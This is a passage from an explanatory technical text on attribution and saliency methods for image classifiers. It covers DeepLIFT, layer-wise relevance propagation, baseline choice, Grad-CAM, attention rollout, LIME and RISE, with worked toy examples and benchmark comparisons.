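Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that pictures that mix real and baseline pixels may look so unlike the training data that they distort the attributions. Integrated gradients also uses unusual pictures, but a dimmed photograph is probably closer to the training data than one with some pixels set to the baseline.

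### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT avoids these many runs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network once on the picture and once on a baseline, which they call the reference, and then make a single backward pass. Where the gradient uses the slope of each ReLU at the picture, DeepLIFT uses the ratio

m = Δy / Δz

where Δz is the difference in the ReLU's input between the picture and the reference, and Δy is the difference in its output. These ratios, or multipliers, combine across layers as slopes do, by multiplying along each path and adding up the paths. A pixel's attribution is its overall multiplier times its own difference from the reference.

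In the toy network, the input to h2 rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5, although its slope at the picture is 1. The multiplier of h1 is 2/2 = 1. For x1 the overall multiplier is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the map is again (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In a network with one hidden layer, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients must agree, because each neuron's input changes at a constant rate along the straight path, so its average slope is exactly Δy / Δz. In deeper networks they can differ, and DeepLIFT's result can then depend on how the network is wired as well as on the function it computes.

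DeepLIFT also avoids the gradient's sudden jumps. The gradient map jumped between the nearly identical pictures (0.5, 0.49, 1) and (0.5, 0.51, 1), but the DeepLIFT map only changes from (0.5, 0.49, 0.5) to about (0.495, 0.505, 0.5).

Shrikumar and colleagues call the method described so far the Rescale rule. When the score is the smaller of two inputs, this rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. They consider this misleading because both inputs matter. Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, separates the positive and negative contributions to each ReLU, adds them in both possible orders and averages the effects. In this example, it gives each input half the credit, as the Shapley value does.

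### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the whole logit at the output and redistributes it backward, layer by layer. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach, Binder and colleagues define LRP by the constraint that the shares, which they call relevance, must have the same sum in every layer. They acknowledge that many solutions satisfy this constraint and that some are meaningless. One of their examples satisfies it but gives every input relevance of the same sign as the prediction, so no input can ever count against the prediction.

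Their basic rule divides each neuron's relevance in proportion to what its inputs contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) × Rₖ, with zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ

In this formula, aⱼ is the activation of neuron (or pixel) j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and bₖ is neuron k's added constant, or bias.

For the toy picture, the relevances of the three neurons are their contributions to the logit of 1.5, which are 2, −1 and 0.5. The neuron h1 passes 1 each to x1 and x2, and h3 passes 0.5 to x3. The input to h2 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so x1 and x2 each have a share of 1/1 and the bias has a share of −1/1. Multiplying these shares by h2's relevance of −1 gives −1 for x1, −1 for x2 and +1 for the bias. The pixels end up with (0, 0, 0.5), and the remaining 1.0 is assigned to the bias of h2, which a heat map cannot show.

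Basic LRP gives the same map as gradient times input in any ReLU network. Each neuron's relevance can be written as its activation times a coefficient, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. An active ReLU has aₖ = zₖ, so dividing by zₖ in the rule cancels aₖ and leaves Rⱼ = aⱼ × Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ, summed over the active neurons. The chain rule passes gradients back through the same sum, so basic LRP has the same blind spot for saturated pixels.

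Most practical versions of LRP modify the basic rule. In the table, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sums in the denominators include the bias. The maps are for the toy picture, and they apply the basic rule between the logit and the neurons and the named rule between the neurons and the pixels.

| Rule | Share of Rₖ that goes to j | Map for (1, 1, 1) | Relevance that reaches no pixel |
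|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (LRP-0) | aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ | (0, 0, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε × sign(zₖ)) | (0.04, 0.04, 0.45) | 0.96 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ) / Σ aₗ(wₗₖ + γw⁺ₗₖ) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.5) | 0.33 |
| Positive-only | aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ / Σ aₗw⁺ₗₖ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The epsilon rule prevents division by values close to zero and absorbs some relevance where a neuron's inputs are weak or cancel out. It stays close to the basic rule. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a 2026 study, applied it with ε = 0.1 to a network trained on a simple three-variable model of chaotic behaviour, and the results still resembled gradient times input.

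The gamma rule, from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019), favours positive contributions and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. In the toy network, the positive-only rule ignores the −1 in the input to h2, so x1 and x2 share h2's relevance of −1 and get −0.5 each. Each also gets 1 from h1, for a total of 0.5.

The positive-only rule matches integrated gradients here, but the match depends on where one applies the rule. Between the neurons and the logit, it would drop h2 and divide the 1.5 points between h1 and h3 in the ratio 2 to 0.5, giving the map (0.6, 0.6, 0.3). This map is also complete, but x3 now gets half as much of the score as x1.

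Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output and the gamma or positive-only rule for the convolutional layers below. Their reason is that the basic rule follows the gradient closely, and the gradient of a deep network is noisy. They also interpret most of the rules as first-order Taylor expansions made separately at each neuron, with a different reference point for each rule. For the basic rule, all the neuron's inputs are zero at the reference point, which is usually far from their actual values. The epsilon rule moves the reference point closer to those values. Users of LRP therefore choose a baseline implicitly when they choose a rule.

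### Which baseline?

The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the choice of method. Suppose the baseline for the toy picture is mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), instead of black. Its score is already 1.25, because x1 and x2 add up to 1. h2 stays active between grey and white, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5) throughout and integrated gradients gives (0, 0, 0.25). Shapley values give the same result. x1 and x2 correctly get no credit relative to grey, because the network scores two grey wheel pixels as highly as two bright ones.

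A black baseline has the opposite weakness. Integrated gradients then assigns zero to every black pixel, as gradient times input does, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. For the picture (1, 1, 0), which has a score of 1, the attributions with a black baseline are (0.5, 0.5, 0). With a white baseline they are (0, 0, −0.5), so only the black pixel gets a nonzero attribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content. They note that a picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until its "elephant" score is zero, but traces of the picture would then appear in the map. A black image and random noise both meet their conditions. They lean towards black for the look of the map, which may show edges more cleanly. Shrikumar and colleagues tell users to ask what they want to measure differences against. They use black for handwritten digits, where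 black is the background. For DNA sequences, one of their options is to shuffle the letters many times and average the results. Photographs have no such natural procedure.

Several methods address the problem by replacing the single baseline. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, and Deep SHAP does the same for DeepLIFT, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). Averaging the toy results for the black and grey baselines gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.375). These add up to 0.875, which is the picture's score minus the average score of the two baselines. The average no longer depends on one arbitrary colour, but it mixes explanations of two different score differences and depends on which baselines are used.

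Blur-IG starts from a blurred copy and gradually sharpens it, so a black ball on a white background can gain attribution near its edge, where blurring had turned it grey. Guided IG keeps the two endpoints and chooses a path through regions with small gradients. For LRP, the same objection applies at the lowest layer, where the basic and epsilon rules multiply by the pixel's value. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls the resulting zeros an obvious sign of bias and points to special rules for the input layer. One of them, the zᴮ rule, replaces the contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ with

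xᵢwᵢⱼ − l × w⁺ᵢⱼ − h × w⁻ᵢⱼ

where l and h are the lowest and highest possible pixel values and w⁻ is the weight where it is negative. With l = 0 and h = 1, a black pixel with a weight of −1 contributes 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. It gets credit for being dark where brightness would have hurt.

Myana and colleagues compared path methods on six ImageNet classifiers, three convolutional networks and three vision transformers. They measured how quickly the class score rose when the highest-ranked pixels were added first (the insertion test) and how quickly it fell when those pixels were removed first (the deletion test), with faster changes indicating a better ranking. In both tests, Blur-IG did better than plain integrated gradients on three networks and worse on the other three. Guided IG did worse on all six in the deletion test. Changing the path or the starting point did not consistently improve the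 results.

Changing how each step divides the score did help. Integrated gradients divides each small rise in the score along the path among the pixels, roughly in proportion to their derivatives. A variant called IDGI uses the squares of the derivatives instead, and it beat integrated gradients on all six networks in both tests. On the toy picture it gives (0.56, 0.56, 0.39), with more of the score going to the pixels with the steepest slopes.

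Myana and colleagues' own method, ERIG, divides each step with a softmax of the squared derivatives. A temperature τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on a few pixels. Its average lead in these tests was only 0.44%, but its maps changed about 47 times less under small changes to the picture than those of the next-best method. Part of that steadiness comes with a drawback, because a softmax never gives exactly zero. If the toy network had a fourth pixel that it ignored completely, ERIG with the recommended τ = 3 would give that pixel 0.32 of the 1.5 points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists a score of zero for any input without effect among the common requirements.

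### Backward rules as a game

LRP has many rules, so users have to choose among them. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) objects that users have to adjust γ, ε and the other parameters, or mix several rules, for each dataset. *EVO-LRP* (2025) automates the adjustment with an evolutionary search, which tries many settings and repeatedly varies the best ones. The search maximises a score, so how well the resulting maps explain the network depends on how good that score is.

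*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives these rules a common framework by treating the backward pass as a two-player game. A token starts at the logit and moves back towards the pixels. In the simpler version, the player whose turn it is stops at inactive neurons and continues at active ones. The token then moves to a randomly chosen next neuron, with probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the other player. For each pixel, the framework counts how often the token arrives on each player's turn, scaled by the total size of the weights along the route. The difference between the two counts is the gradient.

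In the toy network, the token goes from the logit to h1 with a probability of 40%, to h2 with 40% and to h3 with 20%. After scaling, the first player's counts are (1, 1, 0.5), and the opponent's, which all come through h2, are (1, 1, 0). Their difference is the same (0, 0, 0.5) as before. x1 has strong routes for the class and equally strong routes against it, which cancel in the gradient but remain separate in the two counts.

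In the second version, the players choose the route themselves, and a temperature τ sets how much they are rewarded for spreading their choices. At τ = 1, the game reproduces the αβ rule of LRP, in which a neuron passes back α times its relevance through its positive contributions and −β times its relevance through its negative ones, with α − β = 1. The positive-only rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. A lower τ concentrates the routes on the strongest connections and gives new variants of the rule.

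The researchers compared these variants with existing methods on ViT-B/16, the base vision transformer, using 565 photographs with exact outlines of the objects. They ran each method with the settings that had produced the best match to such outlines on 50 other photographs. Localisation is the share of the attribution that falls on the object. Pixel flipping removes the top-ranked 20% of pixels in order and tracks the remaining score, so a lower score is better. Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map under slight noise.

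| Method | Localisation | Pixel flipping | Sensitivity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 | 1.12 |
| Kernel SHAP, 80 superpixels | 0.565 | 7.50 | 0.897 | 6.71 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 | 0.10 |
| LRP, αβ rule (game at τ = 1) | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 | 0.10 |
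| Tuned game (τ = 0.4) | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 | 0.17 |

AttnLRP is a version of LRP with special rules for attention. Both AttnLRP and the gamma rule beat the gradient, SmoothGrad and Kernel SHAP on all three quality measures, and they take at most about a tenth as long as SmoothGrad. This is strong evidence for LRP on this network, though the gamma rule's parameters came from a search and the plain gradient has none to tune.

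The tuned game has the best localisation, and it also led on a second dataset and on two convolutional networks, though narrowly on one of them. But it does worse than both of these LRP methods at pixel flipping, which is closer to testing what the network uses. Choosing its settings for faithfulness instead narrowed the gap to 6.78 against 6.43. A network may well use the water around a boat, and a map that leaves out the water would then be less faithful but score higher on localisation. The researchers warn that sharper routing can remove evidence that the network relies on but that lies outside the object's outline.

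The αβ rule's low sensitivity to noise in the picture may be partly due to its maps depending too little on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. Even with every layer randomised, the αβ maps had a rank correlation with the original maps of 0.454 in magnitude, the highest of all the methods. The loss of the trained weights did affect the backward calculation, because the routes of the token changed drastically from the first randomised layer onwards. Much of that information disappeared when the researchers added up the routes into one number per pixel.

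## Class activation maps and attention maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) traces the score back only to the last convolutional layer, whereas integrated gradients and LRP trace it to the pixels. That layer keeps a rough layout of the picture, and its neurons respond to larger structures such as heads or wheels. The result is a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 values, which software then enlarges to the size of the picture.

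### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived the map from a network with a very simple ending. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map over all its positions, a step called global average pooling. A single linear layer then turns the averages into logits. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the activation of unit k at row i and column j, Z the number of positions, and wₖ the weight from unit k to the class. Leaving out the added constant, the logit is

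S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

Swapping the order of the two sums doesn't change the result:

S = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ, with Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ

The grid M is the class activation map. Its entries add up to the logit when divided by Z, so CAM satisfies completeness relative to a baseline where the last layer is all zeros.

Suppose the last layer has two units with 2 by 2 feature maps and weights of 1 and −0.5. Unit 1 has activations of 4 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row. Unit 2 has 0 and 0 in the top row and 4 and 4 in the bottom row. Both maps average 2, so the logit is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Each entry in the table is one unit's contribution to this logit at one position, wₖAᵏᵢⱼ / 4.

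| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Both units (CAM / 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| All positions | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. Zhou and colleagues found that, in one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. They also used the maps to locate objects by drawing boxes around them, with an error of 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. A more complex rule for drawing the boxes reduced Zhou and colleagues' error to 37.1%.

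The drawback is that most networks at the time ended in several fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers and retrain, so the map explains the retrained network, not the original. Retraining without the layers usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Grad-CAM and its variants

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by using derivatives in place of the weights wₖ. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the logit with respect to every activation in the chosen layer and averages the derivatives over each feature map:

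αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the derivative is wₖ/Z at every position, so αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by Z. In the example, the weights become 0.25 and −0.125, and the last column of the table shows the map.

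With more layers above the feature maps, the derivative can differ between positions, and averaging removes these differences. If raising a unit's activation at the top left increases the logit, and raising it at the bottom right lowers the logit by the same amount, the unit's average weight is zero. The unit then contributes nothing to the map, although the network uses it in both places. The map also loses completeness.

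Several variants change how Grad-CAM weights the activations. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative instead of averaging the derivatives, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) explains. LayerCAM does the same but keeps only positive derivatives. In the example, it would drop unit 2 and give the bottom right corner 0.5, where Grad-CAM gives 0. Score-CAM uses no derivatives. It enlarges each feature map, multiplies the picture by it, runs the network on the result and uses the class score as that feature map's weight. A layer with 512 units therefore needs 512 runs.

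### What the ReLU removes

In the example, the ReLU changes the four values (1, 0.5, −0.5, 0) to (1, 0.5, 0, 0). The new values add up to 1.5, although the logit is 1. The two bottom corners are now both 0, but the left one held evidence against the class, and the right one held equal evidence for and against it.

Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. Removing it raised the error in locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to keep the ReLU for finding objects, but a weaker one for explaining a score, since evidence against the class is part of the score. Their other results also suggest that how well a map locates objects is a poor guide to how well it explains a score. Taking the absolute value of every derivative, which treats evidence against the class as evidence for it, reduced the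 error slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%. They point out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so a map that mixes classes up has little effect on the error.

### What enlarging adds

Grad-CAM enlarges its grid by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest grid values. If the picture in the example is 4 by 4 pixels, the left column of the enlarged map is 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 from top to bottom. The third pixel lies in the bottom left quarter, where the evidence was against the class, but the heat map shows weak evidence for the class there.

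Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels turns 49 values into 50,176, or 1,024 pixels for each value the network computed. The heat map's smooth outlines come from the interpolation. Each value's position is also approximate, because an activation in a deep layer depends on pixels well outside its own square.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured how much this matters on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. One of their networks was Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and ends in a 7 by 7 grid. Its hit rate, the share of photographs in which Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside the box around the object, was 1.00. The boxes were easy to hit because they covered 59% of the picture on average. Only 51% of the map's total value fell inside the object's outline.

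Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but noisier maps. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) proposed RefineCAM, which multiplies the maps from earlier layers by those from deeper ones to suppress the noise. Guided Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, multiplies the enlarged map by guided backpropagation. Its fine detail therefore comes from guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change with the class.

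### The same contributions, added up by neuron

CAM and Grad-CAM are intermediate between pixel explanations and neuron explanations because they assign each unit a weight before producing a map. In the table, adding across the units gives the map, and adding down the positions gives each unit's total (2 for unit 1 and −1 for unit 2).

Ablation measures exactly these totals. Setting unit 1 to zero everywhere lowers the logit from 1 to −1, and setting unit 2 to zero everywhere raises it from 1 to 2. CAM sums the same eight numbers over units to give one value per position, while ablation sums them over positions to give one value per unit. In a network with more layers above the feature maps, the match is only approximate, because Grad-CAM's weights describe the effect of small changes and ablating a neuron is a large change.

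### Why attention weights are not attributions

Vision transformers seem to have a built-in heat map. In each attention head, the class token gives every token a weight. Arranging the weights of the 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid makes a plausible picture of which parts of the image the network used.

The network multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The weight between one token and another depends on how well the first token's query matches the second's key, and a softmax makes the first token's weights add up to 1. The first token's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, write out this sum to show that each token contributes its weight times its transformed value.

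A patch's contribution to the logit therefore depends on both its attention weight and how its value affects the logit. Suppose the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.8 and patch B a weight of 0.2, and that each unit of weight raises the logit by 0.1 for A and by 3 for B. A then contributes 0.08 and B contributes 0.6, over seven times as much, although A has four times the attention. The attention map would look the same if B's value lowered the logit. It would also look the same for every class, because the network computes the attention weights before any logit.

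Depth adds another problem, since tokens in later layers hold information from many patches, which the MLPs have combined in nonlinear ways. A high weight on a token in layer 12 doesn't mean that the pixels at that token's position mattered. (Some vision transformers also have artefacts in their attention maps that researchers have traced to particular neurons.)

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout addresses the mixing between tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace the class token's information back through all the layers by multiplying their attention matrices. They also account for the residual connections, through which each token keeps its old content and adds the new to it. In the form that Nishankar and colleagues give, the rule is

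R_l = ½ × (A_l + I) × R_(l−1), starting from R₀ = I

Here A_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the old content. The map is the class token's row of the final R.

For example, a model might have a class token, two patches and two layers. In the first layer, patch 2 attends only to patch 1, and the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second, the class token attends only to patch 2. The last layer's attention map therefore puts all the weight on patch 2. But rollout gives patches 1 and 2 a share of 0.25 each, because half of patch 2's content after the first layer came from patch 1. The other 0.5 stays with the class token.

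By using a factor of ½, rollout assumes that old and new content always matter equally. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, notes that rollout also assumes that tokens combine linearly according to the attention weights. Rollout ignores the values and the MLPs, and its map is still the same for every class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the tokens' contents change.

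Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each patch. The number of steps it needs grows as the square of the number rollout needs. For the base vision transformer, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, their formulas give about 217 billion steps for attention flow and 466,000 for rollout, ignoring constant factors.

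### Adding the class with gradients

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the class logit with respect to that weight. In the example with patches A and B, these derivatives are 0.1 and 3, so the products are 0.08 and 0.6, which equal the two patches' contributions. The gradient therefore accounts for the values and the class, which the raw weights leave out.

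The methods use the class gradients differently. Grad-SAM weights the attention maps with them, and Gradient Attention Rollout builds them into the rollout across layers. *GMAR* (2025) uses them to weight each head in the rollout. LeGrad drops the attention weights and uses only the gradients. All of these methods can miss important features when the score has saturated, because the gradients are then close to zero, and none traces the score through the MLPs step by step.

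### Relevance propagation through attention

The core LRP rules apply to weighted sums whose weights are fixed after training, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor so that the total stays the same. For example, in 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its derivative gives 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. These add up to 12, twice the product, so each is halved to 3.

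The backward pass through an attention head has three steps:

1. Half of the relevance goes to the values and half to the attention weights.
2. A linear approximation of the softmax at its current inputs passes the weights' share back to the matches between queries and keys.
3. Half of that goes to the queries and half to the keys.

Relevance passes unchanged through layer normalisation, which rescales each token. The calculation takes little compute, because a program can do it in one backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a study of forecasting, calculates relevance this way.

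Jeanneret and colleagues instead changed the network, as Zhou and colleagues had done for CAM. In their transformer, patches never exchange information, and the class token only collects information from them and never passes through an MLP. The final class token is therefore a sum over patches and layers. Applying the linear classifier to each patch's part of that sum gives a map whose values add up to the logit, but this works only for a network trained in this form.

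### Comparisons on transformers

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks. The table has their results for four of the methods on ViT-B/16. The hit rate is the share of photographs in which the map's highest point falls inside the object's box. A lower sensitivity means a steadier map.

| Method | Hit rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.94 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 |
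| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 17.18 |
| Random point | 0.61 | n/a |

Rollout is the steadiest method, but mainly because its maps are nearly flat. Their highest points are hardly better placed than random ones. Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average with ratios of higher derivatives. Nishankar and colleagues argue that when every token attends to every other, the denominators of these ratios can approach zero and make the weights explode.

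Grad-CAM comes first in this test but last in another. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) reports deletion and insertion tests on the same type of network with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM scored 0.286 for deletion, where lower is better, and 0.498 for insertion, where higher is better. Seven other existing methods scored between 0.142 and 0.186 for deletion and between 0.554 and 0.638 for insertion. LeGrad scored 0.167 and 0.567 and took less than half as long as Grad-CAM.

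One likely reason is that a map can peak on the object and still rank the rest of the picture badly. Another is that Grad-CAM can be implemented in different ways on a transformer. The logits of ViT-B/16 depend only on the class token, so their gradient with respect to the final patch tokens is zero, and users have to pick an earlier point in the network. Nishankar and colleagues got a sensitivity of 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another.

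*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) illustrates that rollout does not take the class into account. The paper removes the 196 patches one by one and scores each method by how much better the class prediction holds up when the lowest-ranked patches go first than when the highest-ranked do. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.269, LRP 0.340, and two methods related to CAM, AGCAM and BiCAM, scored 0.369 and 0.382. In a two-class test on the VOC photographs, rollout fell to 0.148, while the other three scored between 0.403 and 0.463.

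Rollout can still outperform other methods on some data. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), it had a deletion score of 0.221 (lower is better) with a small vision transformer on the industrial dataset WM-811K. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random ranking at 0.480. On MVTec, another industrial dataset, RISE, which uses random masks, beat both rollout and the last layer's attention. How methods rank on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how they will rank on another.

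The type of transformer also matters. Of the eight networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, rollout and AttnLRP had defined rules only for ViT-B/16. On EfficientViT-B2, which replaces the softmax in attention with a linear formula that needs less computation, Grad-CAM's hit rate fell to 0.55, below that of a random point. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, attribute this to the lack of a final spatial grid, but the benchmark's own check found a 7 by 7 grid in that network. The more convincing explanation is that the grid's values were much more even across the picture than Swin-B's.

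*HiLRP* also reports a problem with using AttnLRP on such networks. When an operation has no rule, programs fall back on plain gradients. On five newer networks, this made the total relevance either shrink to exactly zero in the deeper layers or grow several times too large, though the maps still located the objects well. HiLRP sorts a network's operations into four types and gives each type a rule that preserves the total.

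## Changing the image and measuring the score

A researcher can hide part of a picture, run the network again and measure how far the score falls. This doesn't require derivatives, activations or attention weights, so it works on any classifier, even one that is only accessible over the internet, and it needs no special rule for attention or any other operation. But it takes many runs per picture, and the altered pictures may be unlike any the network was trained on.

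### Hiding one part at a time

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network recognised objects or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map of the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on a wheel.

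In the teaching chapter *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) finds this kind of analysis useful and intuitive but points out that the grey square is an arbitrary choice. A blurred circle would be just as reasonable and might give a different map.

In the toy picture (1, 1, 1), blacking out x1 or x2 alone doesn't change the score, and blacking out x3 lowers it by 0.5. The map is therefore (0, 0, 0.5), the same as the gradient. Blacking out x1 and x2 together lowers the score by 1.0, to 0.5, but no single-pixel test reveals this drop. Blacking out a larger square would reveal it only if the two pixels were neighbours, and wouldn't separate their effects.

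Hiding a pixel tests whether it is necessary when all the others are visible. Showing a pixel alone against the black baseline tests whether it is sufficient, and here the scores are 1, 1 and 0.5. Either x1 or x2 is sufficient for a score of 1, and neither is necessary. If we only hid single pixels, we would conclude that the wheel in the truck picture doesn't matter, but if we only showed them alone, we would conclude that each pixel showing the wheel is worth two thirds of the score.

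### LIME

LIME hides many parts at once, in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for classifiers of any kind. According to *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), the image version has three steps:

1. A segmentation program divides the picture into superpixels.
2. LIME greys out random sets of superpixels and records the classifier's score for each altered picture.
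3. It fits a linear model to these scores, with one coefficient per superpixel.

Let z be a list of ones and zeros showing which superpixels are visible, f(z) the classifier's score for that altered picture and g(z) the linear model's prediction. LIME minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the altered picture and the original. The weight π makes pictures close to the original count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of superpixels in the explanation, to 10 in their image example, so that people can take it in.

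The toy picture has only eight possible masks, so the fit can use all of them. With equal weights and a constant term, a pixel's coefficient is the average score when it is visible minus the average score when it is hidden. For x1 these averages are 1.25 and 0.75, and the three coefficients are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). These are also the Shapley values, but only because the redundant group has two members. If three pixels were redundant, the equal-weight fit would assign each of them 0.25, which adds up to 0.75 of the 1 point they share. The Shapley value would assign each of them a third.

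With LIME's distance weights, the coefficients depend on σ. At σ = 1 they are (0.27, 0.27, 0.5), and as σ shrinks they approach (0, 0, 0.5), the map from hiding one pixel at a time. How much credit redundant evidence gets therefore depends on what the researcher counts as near the original picture.

A linear model can also fit badly. The equal-weight fit is g = 0.25 + 0.5 × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃), which is wrong by 0.25 on all eight masks because no sum of separate contributions can represent redundancy. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error on the sampled pictures and reporting it to the user. They also describe a problem that no choice of superpixels could fix, in which a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding parts of the picture will not show that the tone was the reason.

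The segmentation is another weak point, since every pixel in a superpixel gets the same value. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic segmentation works poorly when the picture is noisy or something partly covers the object, and lets users draw the regions themselves. This may give more sensible regions, but the explanation then also depends on what the user expects to matter.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid superpixels. Their program fills a 7 by 7 grid with random ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the picture, and cuts out a randomly shifted piece as the mask. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges, and the random shifts let the final map be finer than the grid. With N masks Mᵢ, the value of pixel u is

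S(u) = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(u)

where x ⊙ Mᵢ is the picture darkened by the mask and E[M] is the average mask value. If one ignores the soft edges, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows, this is simply the average score over the masks that keep the pixel.

For the toy picture, that average is 1.25 for every pixel. A fourth pixel that the network ignored would get 1.0, the average score over all masks, rather than zero. RISE values are therefore meaningful only relative to one another, and a map rescaled to run from blue to red no longer shows whether the differences were large.

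Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to examine a photograph of sheep in which a network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, possibly because the training data contained few black sheep. On ResNet50, RISE also ranked pixels better than LIME in both of their tests, scoring 0.108 against 0.122 for deletion (lower is better) and 0.727 against 0.694 for insertion (higher is better). But RISE used 8,000 runs per picture and LIME only 1,000, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the method. Some RISE maps were noisy even with 8,000 masks.

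### Optimised masks

Random masks spend most of their runs on uninformative combinations. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one good mask by gradient descent, which means that they need access to the network's derivatives. Let m(u) be 1 where the picture stays visible and 0 where the mask removes it, and let m ⊗ x be the masked picture. They define two problems:

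- Deletion: minimise λ × Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + f(m ⊗ x)
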